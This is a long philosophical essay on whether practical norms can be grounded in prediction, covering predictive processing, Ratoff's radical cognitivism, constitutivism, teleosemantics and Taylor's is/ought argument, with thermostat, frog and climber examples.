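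But the action most common among past successes can differ from the action most likely to succeed. Suppose a household heats a room with a boiler on 90 evenings and a wood stove on 10, and the room gets warm enough on 80 of the boiler evenings and all 10 of the stove evenings. The boiler was used on 80 of the 90 warm evenings, so it is the most probable next entry in a record of those evenings. The stove is the better choice because it worked every time, while the boiler worked only 89% of the time, but a record of successes leaves out the ten cold evenings that show this.

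The proof relies on the false assumption that labelling a future as right subtracts the same amount from its probability, however probable that future was. ACI calculates probabilities by Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to sequences that short programs can generate. Adding a fixed number of bits to a program multiplies its weight by a fixed fraction. If the labels had this effect, every future would be equally likely to be right, and the theorem wouldn't follow.

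Even a correct version of the theorem wouldn't ground norms in predictions, because the norm comes from the judgement function. Someone has to decide which evenings went right before there is a precedent to continue. A later post, *ACI#6*, drops the question of what an agent should do and presents the model as purely descriptive.

### Is a set point a prediction?

A set point is the value that a controller compares with its input, such as the 20 °C on a thermostat's dial. An optimistic prior that never changes serves the same function, so it's fair to ask what we gain by calling it a prediction. The question matters to some AI alignment researchers because they hope to explain human values as the minimisation of prediction error.

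Describing a system's goals as predictions gives us no information about which goals it has. We can redescribe a thermostat set to 20 °C as predicting 20 °C, but we can also redescribe one that heats a room to 177 °C as predicting 177 °C. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) makes a related point against the philosopher William Ratoff, who argued that predictive processing undermines the separation between an agent's goals and its intelligence. The post raises the concern that AI agents can have arbitrary goals, most of which would not be friendly to humanity. Calling those goals predictions doesn't rule any of them out.

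The word "prediction" can also mislead, because a system normally has reason to revise a false prediction. Evolution presumably set an animal's appetite for sugar by what helped its ancestors reproduce in places where they seldom got enough. If the appetite were a forecast of how much sugar the animal will find, it would be wrong most of the time, and nothing would correct it. Such set points are usually called "fixed priors", which Kulveit considers a "super unfortunate choice of terminology".

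Predicting something and wanting it also affect planning differently. A householder who predicts that the pipes won't freeze has no reason to drain them, but one who merely wants them not to freeze will think about the nights when they might, and drain them if necessary. A system that stored the goal as an ordinary prediction would ignore the cases it most needs to plan for. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* describes a similar mistake in people, who may treat a bad future as improbable to avoid thinking about it, and then be unprepared when it happens.

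Making a prediction unrevisable isn't enough to produce sensible action either. If an engineer freezes one part of a network that learns to predict its input, the network may just keep a false belief. To act on the frozen part, it needs a way to work out which actions would reduce the error later. Many predictions already extend into the future. Someone who hears the first notes of "Happy Birthday" predicts the next half minute of singing, so an error can concern what is still to come. This shows how a predictive system could look ahead, but not why it would change the world to fit the prediction.

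Curiosity is even harder to explain. Researchers who train AI agents with rewards often add a bonus for reaching unpredictable states, because agents learn more that way. A defender of the theory could say that the brain has a set point for surprise and produces an error signal when things get too predictable. But if every other part of the brain works to reduce surprise, this one has to outweigh them all. It seems simpler to say that the brain has controllers for many things, such as blood sugar, social contact and variety, and that only some of them serve to make predictions accurate.

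*ACI#6* uses "prophecy" for any information that a thing's present state carries about the future, whether the thing predicts that future or controls it. According to the post, there is no need to prefer one interpretation in general, but a simple experiment can often distinguish them. Turning the dial on a working thermostat from 20 to 25 °C warms the room, while making the same change to a written forecast doesn't affect the weather.

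Some states pass both tests, and for these the word "prediction" does add something. In Kulveit's example, a person learns that they will typically be wearing a sweater or jacket when it is about 10 °C outside. This belief helps make itself true by leading them to pick up a sweater on the way out. It is still an ordinary prediction, because they would revise it if they kept finding themselves outside without one. The expectation of a body temperature of 37 °C is also usually correct, but a person with hypothermia keeps shivering instead of coming to expect 30 °C.

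## Whether practical norms are norms of accurate prediction

Someone who believes that they will be wearing a sweater tends to put one on. Some philosophers think that all intentions work this way, and that to intend an act is to believe that one will do it, with the belief helping to bring the act about. If so, the standards for intentions might just be the standards for beliefs, so that any fault in what people decide would be a fault in what they predict.

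Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, defends the most ambitious version of this idea. Radical cognitivism is the view that practical reason, which concerns what to do, is a kind of theoretical reason, which concerns what to believe. The argument has three steps:

1. Desires and intentions are beliefs of particular kinds. An intention is a prediction about what one will do.
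2. Practical reasoning produces intentions, so it is reasoning about what one will do.
3. Epistemic norms, such as the norm of following the evidence, govern all reasoning of that kind. Practical norms are therefore epistemic norms.

Ratoff's main motive is parsimony, since one kind of mental state and one kind of norm would replace two of each. A companion paper, *How should predictive processors conceive of practical reason?* (2023), argues that anyone who accepts predictive processing has already accepted the first step and should accept the others. Ratoff (2024) further concludes that action has the same aim as theoretical reasoning, which is to believe the truth.

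### Deciding as predicting

Suppose you are wondering what to do at midday. On Ratoff's account, you first consider the outcomes you could bring about. You have a lifetime of evidence that people, including you, pursue certain ends, such as their own wellbeing, so you predict that you will pursue those ends again. This prediction is your intention to pursue them, and the evidence for it is your reason.

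You then find the means by treating the end as if you had already observed it and inferring its most likely cause. If you are going to eat a burrito, the best explanation is that you will walk to the food truck, buy one and bite into it, so you predict that you will do those things. The reasoning continues unconsciously until it reaches predictions about how your muscles will contract, and these predictions make them contract.

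Each practical norm then has an epistemic counterpart.

| Norm on intentions | Norm on beliefs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| If you intend an end, intend the necessary means | If you believe *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, believe *q* | You will eat a burrito, and you will eat one only if you walk to the truck, so you will walk to the truck |
| Don't intend acts that you believe to be incompatible | Don't believe contradictory propositions | You shouldn't believe both that you will spend the whole lunch hour at the truck and that you will spend it at your desk |
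| Intend what your reasons support | Believe what your evidence supports | You have always sought out pleasant lunches, so you predict that you will seek one today |

The first two rows are plausible, but they don't show that intentions are beliefs. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, points out that we could explain why intentions should be consistent by supposing only that they involve beliefs. Even this weaker claim is controversial. In an example of Michael Bratman's, someone intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but doubts that they will remember. Holton suggests that such a person may have only a partial intention to match their partial belief. *Why Cognitivism?* examines the standard arguments that intending involves believing and finds none compelling. Ratoff assumes that the claim is defensible.

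The epistemic norms are also stricter in one way. If you intend to eat a burrito but don't intend to walk to the truck, the practical norm allows you either to give up the burrito or to start walking. Epistemic norms require you to give up whichever belief has less support. So if experience suggests that you will be too lazy to walk, you should conclude that you won't eat a burrito, and your intention to eat one disappears along with the belief that you will. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate, who has only a 0.2 chance of writing the review, can't rationally intend to write it unless believing that she will would raise that chance.

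### Intending and foreseeing

The third row needs a restriction, because evidence that you will do something isn't always a reason to do it. Suppose you are about to tell a risqué joke to amuse the guests at a party, and you know it will offend the host. You intend to tell the joke but merely foresee the offence, and your evidence that you will offend the host gives you no reason to do so. Philosophers who treat only intentions as beliefs can say that practical reasoning produces the belief that you will tell the joke but not the belief that you will offend the host. Ratoff can't say this, because under radical cognitivism, practical reasoning isn't a separate kind of reasoning. On Ratoff's view, the two beliefs must therefore differ in content.

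Believing that one will act isn't enough for intending to act. If an evil scientist keeps stimulating the muscles in your arm, you may predict the next spasm without intending it. A belief that represents itself as the cause of the act isn't enough either. In another of Bratman's examples, a pessimistic actor believes that this very belief will make him stumble over his lines. He doesn't intend to stumble, and he doesn't need to plan how to do it.

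Ratoff therefore proposes that you intend an act if you believe that you will do it intentionally, because this very belief puts rational pressure on you to do so. To do something intentionally is to do it as you planned. If you shoot at a man and miss, but the shot starts a stampede of wild pigs that tramples him to death, you have caused his death but haven't killed him intentionally.

You believe that you will tell the joke as a result of this belief, and that you will do so only if you start planning now. You are therefore under rational pressure to either give up one of these beliefs or start planning. If you have good evidence for both, planning requires the smallest change to your beliefs. For Ratoff, planning is just inferring the likely causes of your telling the joke.

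This explanation seems to have a gap. Your two beliefs imply that you will start planning, so consistency requires you to believe that you will. But believing that you will plan isn't planning. Ratoff could say that this belief is itself an intention to plan, but then we need to know how that intention leads to planning, which is the question we started with.

The claim that desires are beliefs has less support, because the 2023 paper on radical cognitivism argues in detail only about intentions. Predictive processing might supply the missing argument, but, as Junker and colleagues argue, only its older version merges desires with beliefs. Ratoff acknowledges that not everyone who works on predictive processing thinks it reduces the practical to the theoretical.

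Junker and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory represent values and probabilities separately, and that their empirical success gives some support to the distinction between desires and beliefs. They quote the philosopher David Lewis: "Any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). A theory with only one kind of mental state is simpler, but that counts in its favour only if it explains as much as its rivals, and so far it doesn't explain how people who agree about all the facts can want different things.

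### Beliefs that make themselves true

When you are undecided, you may have no evidence about which option you will choose, so believing that you will take a particular one seems to go beyond the evidence. The philosopher David Velleman, whose work is the main forerunner of Ratoff's, answers that the belief can supply its own evidence, because you know that having it will lead you to take that option.

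As Holton explains, Velleman defines an intention as an expectation that makes itself true. A desire for the expectation to come true must motivate it, and the expectation must represent itself as working in this way. Requiring the desire excludes cases like that of an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief is keeping him awake. He doesn't intend to stay awake, but he might if he had formed the belief because he wanted to stay awake.

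Velleman connects this account of intention with a general aim. According to the philosopher Paul Katsafanas, he thinks that agents always aim to understand what they are doing and why. You can do this by changing your beliefs to fit your behaviour or by doing what you expect to do. If you expect to go for a walk and then stay on the couch, your own behaviour will puzzle you, so you have a motive to go. In *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman uses "making sense" as a term for what reasons support, and adds that people can act on a motive without acting for a reason. He also treats desires as a separate kind of mental state, so, as Ratoff notes, a desire can give someone a reason to act that isn't evidence about what they will do.

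William James's example of a climber shows how an expectation can help to cause an act. The climber can get off a mountain only by leaping across a gap, and confidence improves the chance of success. Suppose that someone who is 90% confident of clearing the gap has a 90% chance of doing so, while someone who is 5% confident has a 5% chance. Both levels of confidence are correct once the climber has them. We can measure the inaccuracy of each by the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The averages are

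Confident climber: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

Doubtful climber: 0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475

The doubtful climber will almost certainly fall, but he predicts more accurately than the confident one. So if the climber's only aim were accuracy, he would do better to doubt himself. Velleman can say that the climber's desire to survive motivates the confident belief, but then that belief is the better one to form because of the desire. Ratoff can appeal to the climber's long record of trying to stay alive. This record is evidence that he will try to cross, but it doesn't support either confidence or doubt about whether he will succeed.

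The philosopher Rae Langton raised two worries about self-fulfilling beliefs, which Holton illustrates with a box containing a card that has whatever colour you believe it to have. The first is whether you can form a belief about the card's colour just because you know the belief will be true. The second is whether, if you can, it is right to do so, given that beliefs are supposed to fit the world rather than the other way round.

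Velleman's answer seems right about a belief you already have. If you believe that the card is red, you have excellent evidence that it is, because you know how the box works. But you would have equally good evidence that it was blue if you believed that instead, so you can't use the evidence to decide which belief to form. Similarly, your expectation that you'll go for a walk may be well supported once you have it, but this support can't explain why you chose the walk over the couch.

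Ratoff avoids this problem by requiring you to have the evidence before you form the intention. But then it seems someone else's testimony could give you an intention. Suppose a reliable seer tells you that you will murder your father, and that the belief you are about to form will cause you to do it in the way the definition of intention requires. If you believe the seer, the theory seems to imply that you now intend to murder your father, which is absurd.

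Ratoff replies that you can't rationally believe this prophecy. A lifetime of evidence shows that you do things only as ends or as means to ends. You would never murder your father as an end. To intend it as a means, you would have to infer it from an end you intend to pursue and a belief that the murder would serve that end, and accepting the seer's word isn't such an inference. At most, you can foresee that some later belief will lead you to do it.

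This reply works only because the prophecy is so out of character. Suppose the seer says instead that you will help your neighbour tonight, for the neighbour's own sake, as a result of the belief you are now forming. You have often helped people for their own sake, so you have no similar reason to doubt this prophecy. Ratoff's definition then implies that you intend to help. But it seems you could believe the seer and still have to decide whether to help, like the person in Hieronymi's example who is sure a chip will make them decide to go for a walk.

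### Predictable but wrong

Even if intentions are beliefs that evidence can support, good decisions may not be accurate predictions. Because Max hates crowds, if he escapes, it will most likely be because he used the back door, even though going with the crowd is safer. So on Ratoff's account of means-end reasoning, Max should predict that he will use the back door, and intend to.

Finlay could leave Max's inclinations out of the circumstances, but if Max is trying to predict what he will do, epistemic norms don't allow him to ignore relevant evidence. Ratoff could reply that people usually choose effective means, so the most probable means is usually the most effective one. On that reply, the theory's advice is good only for people who already tend to choose well.

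Equally good options cause a related problem. If you are equally likely to take either of two means, epistemic norms require you to suspend judgement, so you would never act. Ratoff suggests that some difference always makes one option more likely. But a small difference isn't enough, because a 51% chance of taking one option doesn't justify believing that you will take it.

The theory has more serious difficulties with ends. White's friend expects to gamble away some money at the track, and may have excellent evidence for this prediction. Unlike the offence to the host at the party, the gambling is intentional, done for the thrill, so Ratoff's restriction doesn't seem to exclude the evidence. The theory would then imply that each previous loss gives the friend more reason to go back. White thinks instead that imperfect agents are responsible for managing their own faults. On this view, the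 prediction is a reason to take precautions, such as asking someone else to look after the money.

Ratoff holds that people's ultimate ends are their own interests, the good of others and what morality requires, with a few possible exceptions such as knowledge and the worship of God. If so, everyone has evidence that they will pursue moral ends, and therefore some reason to do so, whether or not they want to. Ratoff considers this an advantage of the theory. But someone who has always been cruel has much less evidence that they will be kind. Other people's kindness may be some evidence that they will, but a person's own record is usually better evidence. So the theory seems to give people weaker moral reasons the worse they have behaved.

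Velleman's theory has a similar difficulty, because a torturer may fully understand what he is doing and why. A defender could say that the torturer meets the norms of practical reason and fails only by the separate standards of morality. This position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that all practical norms are epistemic.

### Why be an agent?

Velleman and Ratoff both start from an aim that they think all agents share. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, explains why practical reasoning needs such an aim. Hunters told to look for "the quarry" need to know what kind of animal it is, because "the quarry" only means whatever they are hunting. Similarly, an agent told to do what reasons support needs to know what makes something a reason. If all agents aim to understand themselves, this aim could determine what counts as a reason.

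Philosophers call theories that derive norms from the nature of agency constitutivist. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to all of them. The aim of checkmate determines the correct move in chess, but if the building is about to collapse, the player should leave instead of making that move. The rules of chess give players reasons only if they have a reason to play. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim essential to agency. If the shmagent asks why he should be an agent, it doesn't help to tell him what agents aim at.

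One reply is that, unlike chess, agency is inescapable. Korsgaard argues that choosing not to act is itself a kind of action. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) defends constitutivism but rejects this reply, because people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. They can't stop on purpose without first acting, but Silverstein compares this to his office, which he can leave even though he must first do something there. Enoch adds that inescapability wouldn't give agency any authority. If you are falling from a great height and can't stop, there is no point in asking whether you should be falling.

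Silverstein prefers a distinction that Velleman drew between two versions of the shmagent's question. In the first, an agent asks whether to remain an agent, for example when deciding whether to take a nap, or whether to jump on a grenade to save comrades. The norms of agency can settle this question, even if the answer is to stop being an agent. For instance, if action aimed at pleasure, an agent might get more pleasure by sometimes not pursuing anything.

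In the second version, someone who isn't an agent asks for a reason to become one. Silverstein considers this question unintelligible, because only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to act. We could invent the word "raction" for something that rocks do, but this wouldn't give rocks any reasons. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* also argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

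Silverstein suggests that to be a reason may just be to be suitably related to the aim of action, so a constitutivist needs no further norm to give the aim authority. This is the right kind of claim for grounding normativity, and it seems a good reply to the demand for a reason to be an agent, but it works only if the theory has identified the right aim.

According to Silverstein, someone who lacked the constitutive aim wouldn't resemble an agent at all. This is plausible if the aim is very general, such as achieving one's ends, but less so if it is self-understanding or accurate prediction. A nurse might plan her shifts, weigh her patients' needs and regret her mistakes without caring whether she can predict or explain her own behaviour. She would still seem to have reasons to look after her patients. We should doubt a theory that implies she isn't an agent and so has no reasons.

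### Norms from an agent's capacities

In *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, Michael Smith (2018) offers a version of constitutivism that doesn't reduce practical norms to accurate prediction. He starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a "goodness-fixing kind". If you understand what such a kind is, you can rank its members from best to worst. For example, a heart is an organ whose function is to pump enough blood around the body, so we can rank hearts by how well they do this. Smith thinks this ranking is purely descriptive and implies claims about what hearts are supposed to do and when they are defective.

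Smith argues that agents also form a goodness-fixing kind. An agent is anything with the capacities to know the world it lives in and to realise its desires there. These capacities require some capacity to combine desires with beliefs about how to satisfy them. Agents also need a capacity to settle on one of several equally good options, such as identical packets of muesli. Smith calls this capacity "willing", and it lets an agent choose a packet without evidence about which one the agent will take.

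The best agents exercise all these capacities fully. In one of Smith's examples, John wants to become stronger by lifting weights and to gain knowledge by reading, but can't do both at once. Suppose the strengths of these desires are 10 and 8, and John is 60% confident that lifting weights will make him stronger and 90% confident that reading will give him knowledge. Multiplying the strength of each desire by the corresponding confidence gives 6 for lifting weights and 7.2 for reading. If John is fully rational, he will have a stronger desire to read than to lift weights, even though he cares more about becoming stronger.

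Smith suggests that what you have reason to do depends on what an ideal version of you would want you to do. This explains how someone can be predictable and still go wrong. If White's friend wants to keep the money more than to gamble, going to the track is a mistake given the friend's own desires, even if the friend predicted it accurately. Similarly, even if Max is almost certain to use the back door, an ideal version of him would want him to escape through the crowd, because that is more likely to work.

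Like the theories of Velleman and Ratoff, this account has difficulty with a cruel person who knows the world well and gets what they want. Smith admits that the norms derived so far are modest and leave open whether people have reasons to do what is morally right. Smith believes an ideal agent would care about moral ends but leaves the argument for later.

It is also unclear why these capacities should set a standard. We rank hearts by how well they pump because pumping is their function, but Smith defines agents by what they can do, not by what they are for. Combustible things can, by definition, burn, and we can rank them by how easily they do so, but it doesn't follow that a house that burns easily is a better house or that it ought to burn.

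## Whether prediction already presupposes norms

An account that builds norms from a system's predictions assumes that those predictions can be right or wrong. The circularity objection is that this assumption already contains a norm, because to be wrong is to fall short of a standard. *The normativity problem* makes the same point about representation in general: a state with a definite content can represent things correctly or incorrectly, and correctness is normative.

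The objection is more serious for some accounts than for others. Ratoff, who wants to reduce practical norms to epistemic ones, can accept that predictions are subject to epistemic norms. But someone who wants to explain all norms through predictions can't accept this, because grounding runs in only one direction.

One reply is that a false prediction is just a mismatch. If a thermostat forecasts 20 °C and the room reaches only 14 °C, the two numbers differ, and we don't need a norm to say so. This seems right once we know that the thermostat is making a forecast. But a "20" in its memory might instead be the dial setting or yesterday's reading, and then the cold room wouldn't make it false. The harder problem is to explain, without using norms, what makes a state a prediction about the room.

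### The frog and the speck

When a frog snaps its tongue at a speck of debris, we want to say that something in its brain misrepresented the speck as a fly. Philosophers who hoped to explain representation in physical terms first appealed to causal correlation, proposing that a state represents whatever reliably causes it.

Suppose that 80 flies and 20 specks pass the frog, and the same brain state occurs every time. If the state represents whatever it correlates with best, it represents small dark moving things, and the frog has made no mistake. We could instead consider only flies and specks, even though the state correlates less well with either, and then it would represent flies. But in a pond with 20 flies and 80 specks, it would represent specks, and the frog would be mistaken whenever it caught a fly.

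Petersen adds, in the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, that a brain can represent Santa Claus, who has never caused anything.

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information doesn't supply error either. The information that a signal *s* carries about the state of the world *w* is

I = Σ p(s, w) log₂( p(s, w) / (p(s) p(w)) )

Suppose half of all nights are frosty, and a warning light comes on every frosty night and no others. The sum has two terms of 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), so the light carries one bit of information. If an electrician reverses the wiring so that the light comes on only when there is no frost, it still carries one bit, because anyone who knows about the wiring can tell from the light whether there is frost. The formula measures how much someone could learn from the light, but doesn't distinguish a light that is always right from one that is always wrong.

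A commenter on the dialogue notes a similar problem in signalling games, which are simple models of communication where a signal means whatever the listener can infer from it. If the listener sees through a lie and infers the truth, nothing in the model distinguishes the lie from a true statement.

Petersen tentatively draws a dilemma from such difficulties. If the notion of information already includes some normativity, it can explain what things are for, but some normativity remains unexplained. If we can define information without norms, as Shannon does, it may not be enough to ground them. But this shows only that information isn't enough by itself. A theory could still combine it with other non-normative facts, such as facts about the frog's ancestors.

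### Taylor's argument that "is" requires "ought"

Jessica Taylor, a researcher in agent foundations, raises a related problem. Taylor argues that, for people who can justify their beliefs, each "is" claim relies on at least one "ought" claim.

Suppose you believe there is a plate on your desk because you can see it. This is a good reason only if your visual system is there to give you accurate information about nearby objects, and is working well. So you are relying on a view about what your visual system should do. You might check that it works by remembering how coherent the world usually looks, but then you rely on your memory to work as it should, and doubting any part of your mind requires using another part.

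In reply to critics, Taylor set out the argument more formally. Suppose a reasonable agent reflects on one of its beliefs.

1. The agent has the belief and believes that it has it.
2. It believes that the belief comes from a process that works well, and that it is an essential part of this process.
3. It therefore believes that it is doing its own part well.
4. Doing this well is too difficult to happen by accident, so the agent believes that it is trying to.
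5. To try to do something is to have a set point for doing it, in roughly Friston's sense.
6. If the agent believes that it has this set point, then it does, since otherwise it would be incoherent.

Taylor then defines "should" by saying that an agent believes "I should do X" if and only if it has a set point of making "I do X" true. So the agent believes that it should do its part well.

Taylor supports the second step with probabilities. Suppose you initially think there is a 0.5 chance of a plate on the desk, but you also think that your eyes would report a plate whether or not there was one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a plate given the report is

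(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

You can't consistently treat the report as proof of a plate while believing this about your eyes.

One commenter objected that a program that proves theorems of arithmetic makes "is" claims without relying on any "ought". Taylor replied that the program can't reflect on where its axioms come from, that anyone who says it makes claims is interpreting it by a standard under which it could be broken, and that a mathematician who trusts it must accept that it ought to have no bugs. Another commenter answered that the difference between systems that match arithmetic under some interpretation and systems that match it under none doesn't depend on any "ought". Taylor accepted this difference but held that treating the output as a map of something already assumes that it is supposed to correspond to that thing.

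The same commenter pointed out that cats find their way around without thinking that their eyes are for anything, and that we could attribute unspoken "oughts" to a rock as easily as to a cat. Taylor replied that the argument covers only agents that reflect on their beliefs. Treating a cat as relying on its eyesight helps explain how it avoids obstacles, whereas interpreting a rock in a similar way explains nothing.

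Others thought the argument established only conditional "oughts", such as "If you want accurate beliefs, you should check your proofs." One compared this to saying that people with accurate beliefs probably have glasses. Taylor largely accepted the conditional reading but thought the connection was much closer for proofs, because nobody can justifiably believe they have checked a proof without trying to read the notation correctly.

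The argument covers only reflective agents, so it does not seem to establish the general circularity objection. A cat can expect a mouse to come out of a hole, and be wrong, without any view about what its eyes should do. The commenter who raised this example also doubted the fourth and fifth steps of the formal argument. The fifth is open to question because someone could interpret a "+" sign correctly out of habit, without any internal state that works like the dial on a thermostat.

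Taylor's definition also weakens the objection because we can describe a set point without normative terms, as an engineer does with a thermostat. If accepting an "ought" is just having a set point, the "oughts" that reflective agents accept could have a non-normative explanation. But the definition concerns only what agents believe they should do. An accountant with a set point for falsifying the figures would believe they should falsify them, and we would still need to explain why the resulting accounts were wrong. Taylor doesn't claim that every "ought" an agent must accept is true.

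### Probability and what one ought to believe

Finlay's end-relational theory needs probabilities, though it doesn't need any system to make predictions. Some philosophers think that to call rain probable is to say that people ought to expect it. Finlay admits that the theory would be circular if this were right, because it explains "ought" in terms of probability, which would itself have to be explained in terms of "ought".

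The solution is to explain what we ought to believe by what is probable, rather than the reverse. On the end-relational theory, "You ought to believe that it will rain" can be relative to an end, such as believing what is true. It then holds because rain is probable, so the probability can't itself be explained by what we ought to believe. Finlay's analysis of "ought" in terms of "most" also suggests a way to describe probability without norms, on which rain is probable if it falls in most of the possible worlds where the circumstances hold.

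This raises a problem, because there are endlessly many possible worlds and "most" requires some way of weighing them. If the right weights are the ones a reasonable person ought to use, the account is circular again. Records of past escapes might supply suitable weights for Max, but suitable weights are harder to find for events that have happened only once. Finlay's theory still has less to explain than accounts based on a system's own predictions, which must also explain what makes a brain state about something.

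### Error from selection history

Teleosemantics tries to explain representation through biological functions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's version distinguishes a mechanism that produces a signal from one that uses it. In a frog, the visual system produces a signal that the motor system uses to direct the tongue. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors when there was a fly to catch, so the signal represents a fly even when a speck causes it.

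This explains how a state can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a snap uses 1 unit of the frog's energy and a fly provides 10. If only one snap in five catches a fly, the average net gain per snap is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit, so selection could favour the mechanism even though 80% of its signals are false. The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka observes that representing too much can benefit an organism more than missing something.

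Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, apply Millikan's theory to the predictions in predictive processing. Suppose you wake at night and see a sinister figure in the corner. You predict that you will see it better with the light on, and you turn on the light to make this prediction come true. What you see doesn't fit the figure, so your brain adopts the hypothesis that there is a pile of clothes on a chair. On their account, the predictions represent states of the world, and the error signals represent how far off the predictions were. Selection gives both kinds of signal their content, while the brain's larger models get theirs by resembling the structure of the world.

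Selection may leave it somewhat indefinite what the frog's brain state represents, because the frog's ancestors benefited from catching flies and also from catching food. A frog that snaps at a nutritious pellet is mistaken if the state represents a fly, but not if it represents food. Snapping at a speck is a mistake on either interpretation, so selection can explain that error without settling the exact content.

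The theory also implies that a swamp duplicate can't be wrong about anything at first. When the duplicate says that the swamp smells terrible, the words aren't about the swamp, since no history of selection connects them to it. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski suggests that the duplicate's thoughts would soon acquire meaning, because its brain would start adjusting them to fit its surroundings. This is more plausible than requiring natural selection, but Demski has to explain what makes accuracy the aim of those adjustments. The philosopher David Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics, like the theory that water is H₂O, has to account only for the actual world.

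*The normativity problem* argues that selection can't supply the norms that representation requires. But even if it can, anyone who wants to ground norms in predictions still has a problem. The frog's prediction can be wrong only because of what helped its ancestors, so predictions get their standard of correctness from selection.

### Error that a system can detect

Selection can make a state false without the frog being able to tell. The philosopher Mark Bickhard thinks an account of representation should explain how a system can detect its own errors, since errors it can't detect can't guide what it does or help it learn. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, he points out that representation didn't exist just after the Big Bang but does now, so there must be some explanation of how it arose.

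Bickhard's explanation starts with anticipation. When a frog sees something small and dark, its brain state indicates that it can now flick out its tongue and eat. That indication can be false. If the frog flicks its tongue and gets nothing to eat, the interaction doesn't go as anticipated, and the frog's own state changes accordingly. This doesn't require the frog to have a concept of a fly or an observer to point out the mistake.

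A thermostat that forecasts a room's temperature can register that the room is colder than forecast, but comparing two numbers doesn't explain why the difference matters. Bickhard (2008), in *The interactivist model*, therefore bases norms on thermodynamics. Like Barandiaran and Rama, Bickhard ties functions to how a system maintains itself, and counts anticipation as one of them; a frog that keeps anticipating wrongly, for example, will starve.

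In *Part II* (2004), Bickhard also argues that Hume's reasoning would rule out the emergence of anything new, and that we can avoid his conclusion by using definitions that aren't abbreviations. If "ought" abbreviated a longer non-normative phrase, we could replace it with that phrase. But the axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" by how they relate to each other, without supplying a phrase that could replace either word. This removes one reason for thinking that norms can't emerge from facts, but doesn't show that they do.

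A problem with this approach is that some errors seem undetectable. Suppose an experimenter gives the frog a pellet that feels just like a fly but has no food value. Everything the frog anticipated happens, but it still seems to have made a mistake. Bickhard requires only that errors be potentially detectable, and hunger might eventually reveal this one. But if "potentially detectable" covers any error a better frog could detect, we need to know what makes one frog better than another.

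A mismatch also doesn't show which state is wrong. If a thermostat forecast 20 °C and its thermometer reads 14 °C, the forecast may be false or the thermometer may be broken. *Normatywne mechanizmy reprezentacyjne a koherencyjna koncepcja błędu reprezentacyjnego* (2020) defends Bielecka's coherence-based account of detectable error. Checking a reading against others can help identify the faulty state, but a system whose states all agree may still be wrong about the world.

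The philosopher Michał Piekarski goes further and argues that some predictive mechanisms are normative regardless of how anyone evaluates them. Like Bickhard, Piekarski counts a function as normative if it helps keep the system going. An agent that fails to reduce its prediction errors in the long run will cease to exist, so it must choose actions that its predictions support. Piekarski compares this obligation to a moral one.

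The "must" here seems to be Finlay's, with survival as the end, and it doesn't show that the agent ought to survive. Piekarski also holds that an appropriate prediction is enough to justify the action it motivates. If any prediction counted as appropriate, White's friend would be justified in gambling the money away simply because the prediction led to it. If only some predictions count, we need a standard for choosing them, and that standard can't come from the prediction itself.

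Piekarski notes that scientists often call a theory normative if it describes a process as optimising some function. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl fits this description, since friction reduces its energy until it stops. But the marble makes no mistake on the way down, so a theory can be normative in this technical sense without involving the kind of error that the circularity objection is about.

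### Attributing norms and models together

We could also accept the circularity and say that neither norms nor predictions come first. An observer can treat the frog as wanting flies and mistaking a speck for one, or as wanting to hit small dark things and succeeding. Each interpretation includes both a goal and a belief, much as the choice of a good set determines which beliefs an observer can attribute to a regulator. Petersen reports that Dennett accepts the consequence that there are no deep facts about what mental states represent.

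Demski considers a similar approach that doesn't depend on history. A thought counts as optimised for accuracy if the hypothesis that it is optimised for accuracy predicts its features well, however the thought arose. The swamp duplicate's thoughts then have meaning from the start. The drawback is that accidents can also have meaning. Somewhere in the universe, gas particles may briefly form the pattern "1+1=2". Random motion explains gas in general much better than a hidden message does, but the message may be the better hypothesis for that patch of gas at that moment.

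James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's post, replies that meaning requires one mechanism to produce a state and another to use it. This seems a good way to exclude the gas, which has neither mechanism, while including the duplicate's brain, which has both. Diacoumis acknowledges, though, that it may leave open which of several possible users of the state determines its meaning.

A more serious problem is that when we interpret the frog as mistaken, our interpretation is itself a representation that could be wrong. If its content depends on how someone else interprets us, the same problem arises for their interpretation. We can avoid this regress by appealing to the shortest description of the frog's behaviour, whether or not anyone has found it, but that description still depends on a choice of data and background knowledge.

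Attributing goals and beliefs together may be enough for someone who only wants to understand a frog or a robot, just as physicists use the concepts of force and mass together without defining either independently of the other. But attributing them together doesn't give predictions the priority that grounding requires. To explain why snapping at a speck is a mistake, rather than just something we can describe as one, we have to appeal to the frog's ancestry or its need for food, and neither is a prediction.

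## Agents that fail at their goals

A frog that snaps at a speck will probably catch a fly before long, and its catches are part of our evidence that it was after flies. But some behaviour never reaches its goal. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that many accounts of goals can't describe such behaviour, because they define a system's goal by the outcome its behaviour reaches. In one of his examples, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole but no mouse comes out. If the cat's goal has to be an outcome it reaches, then it wasn't after a mouse, so it can't have failed to catch one.

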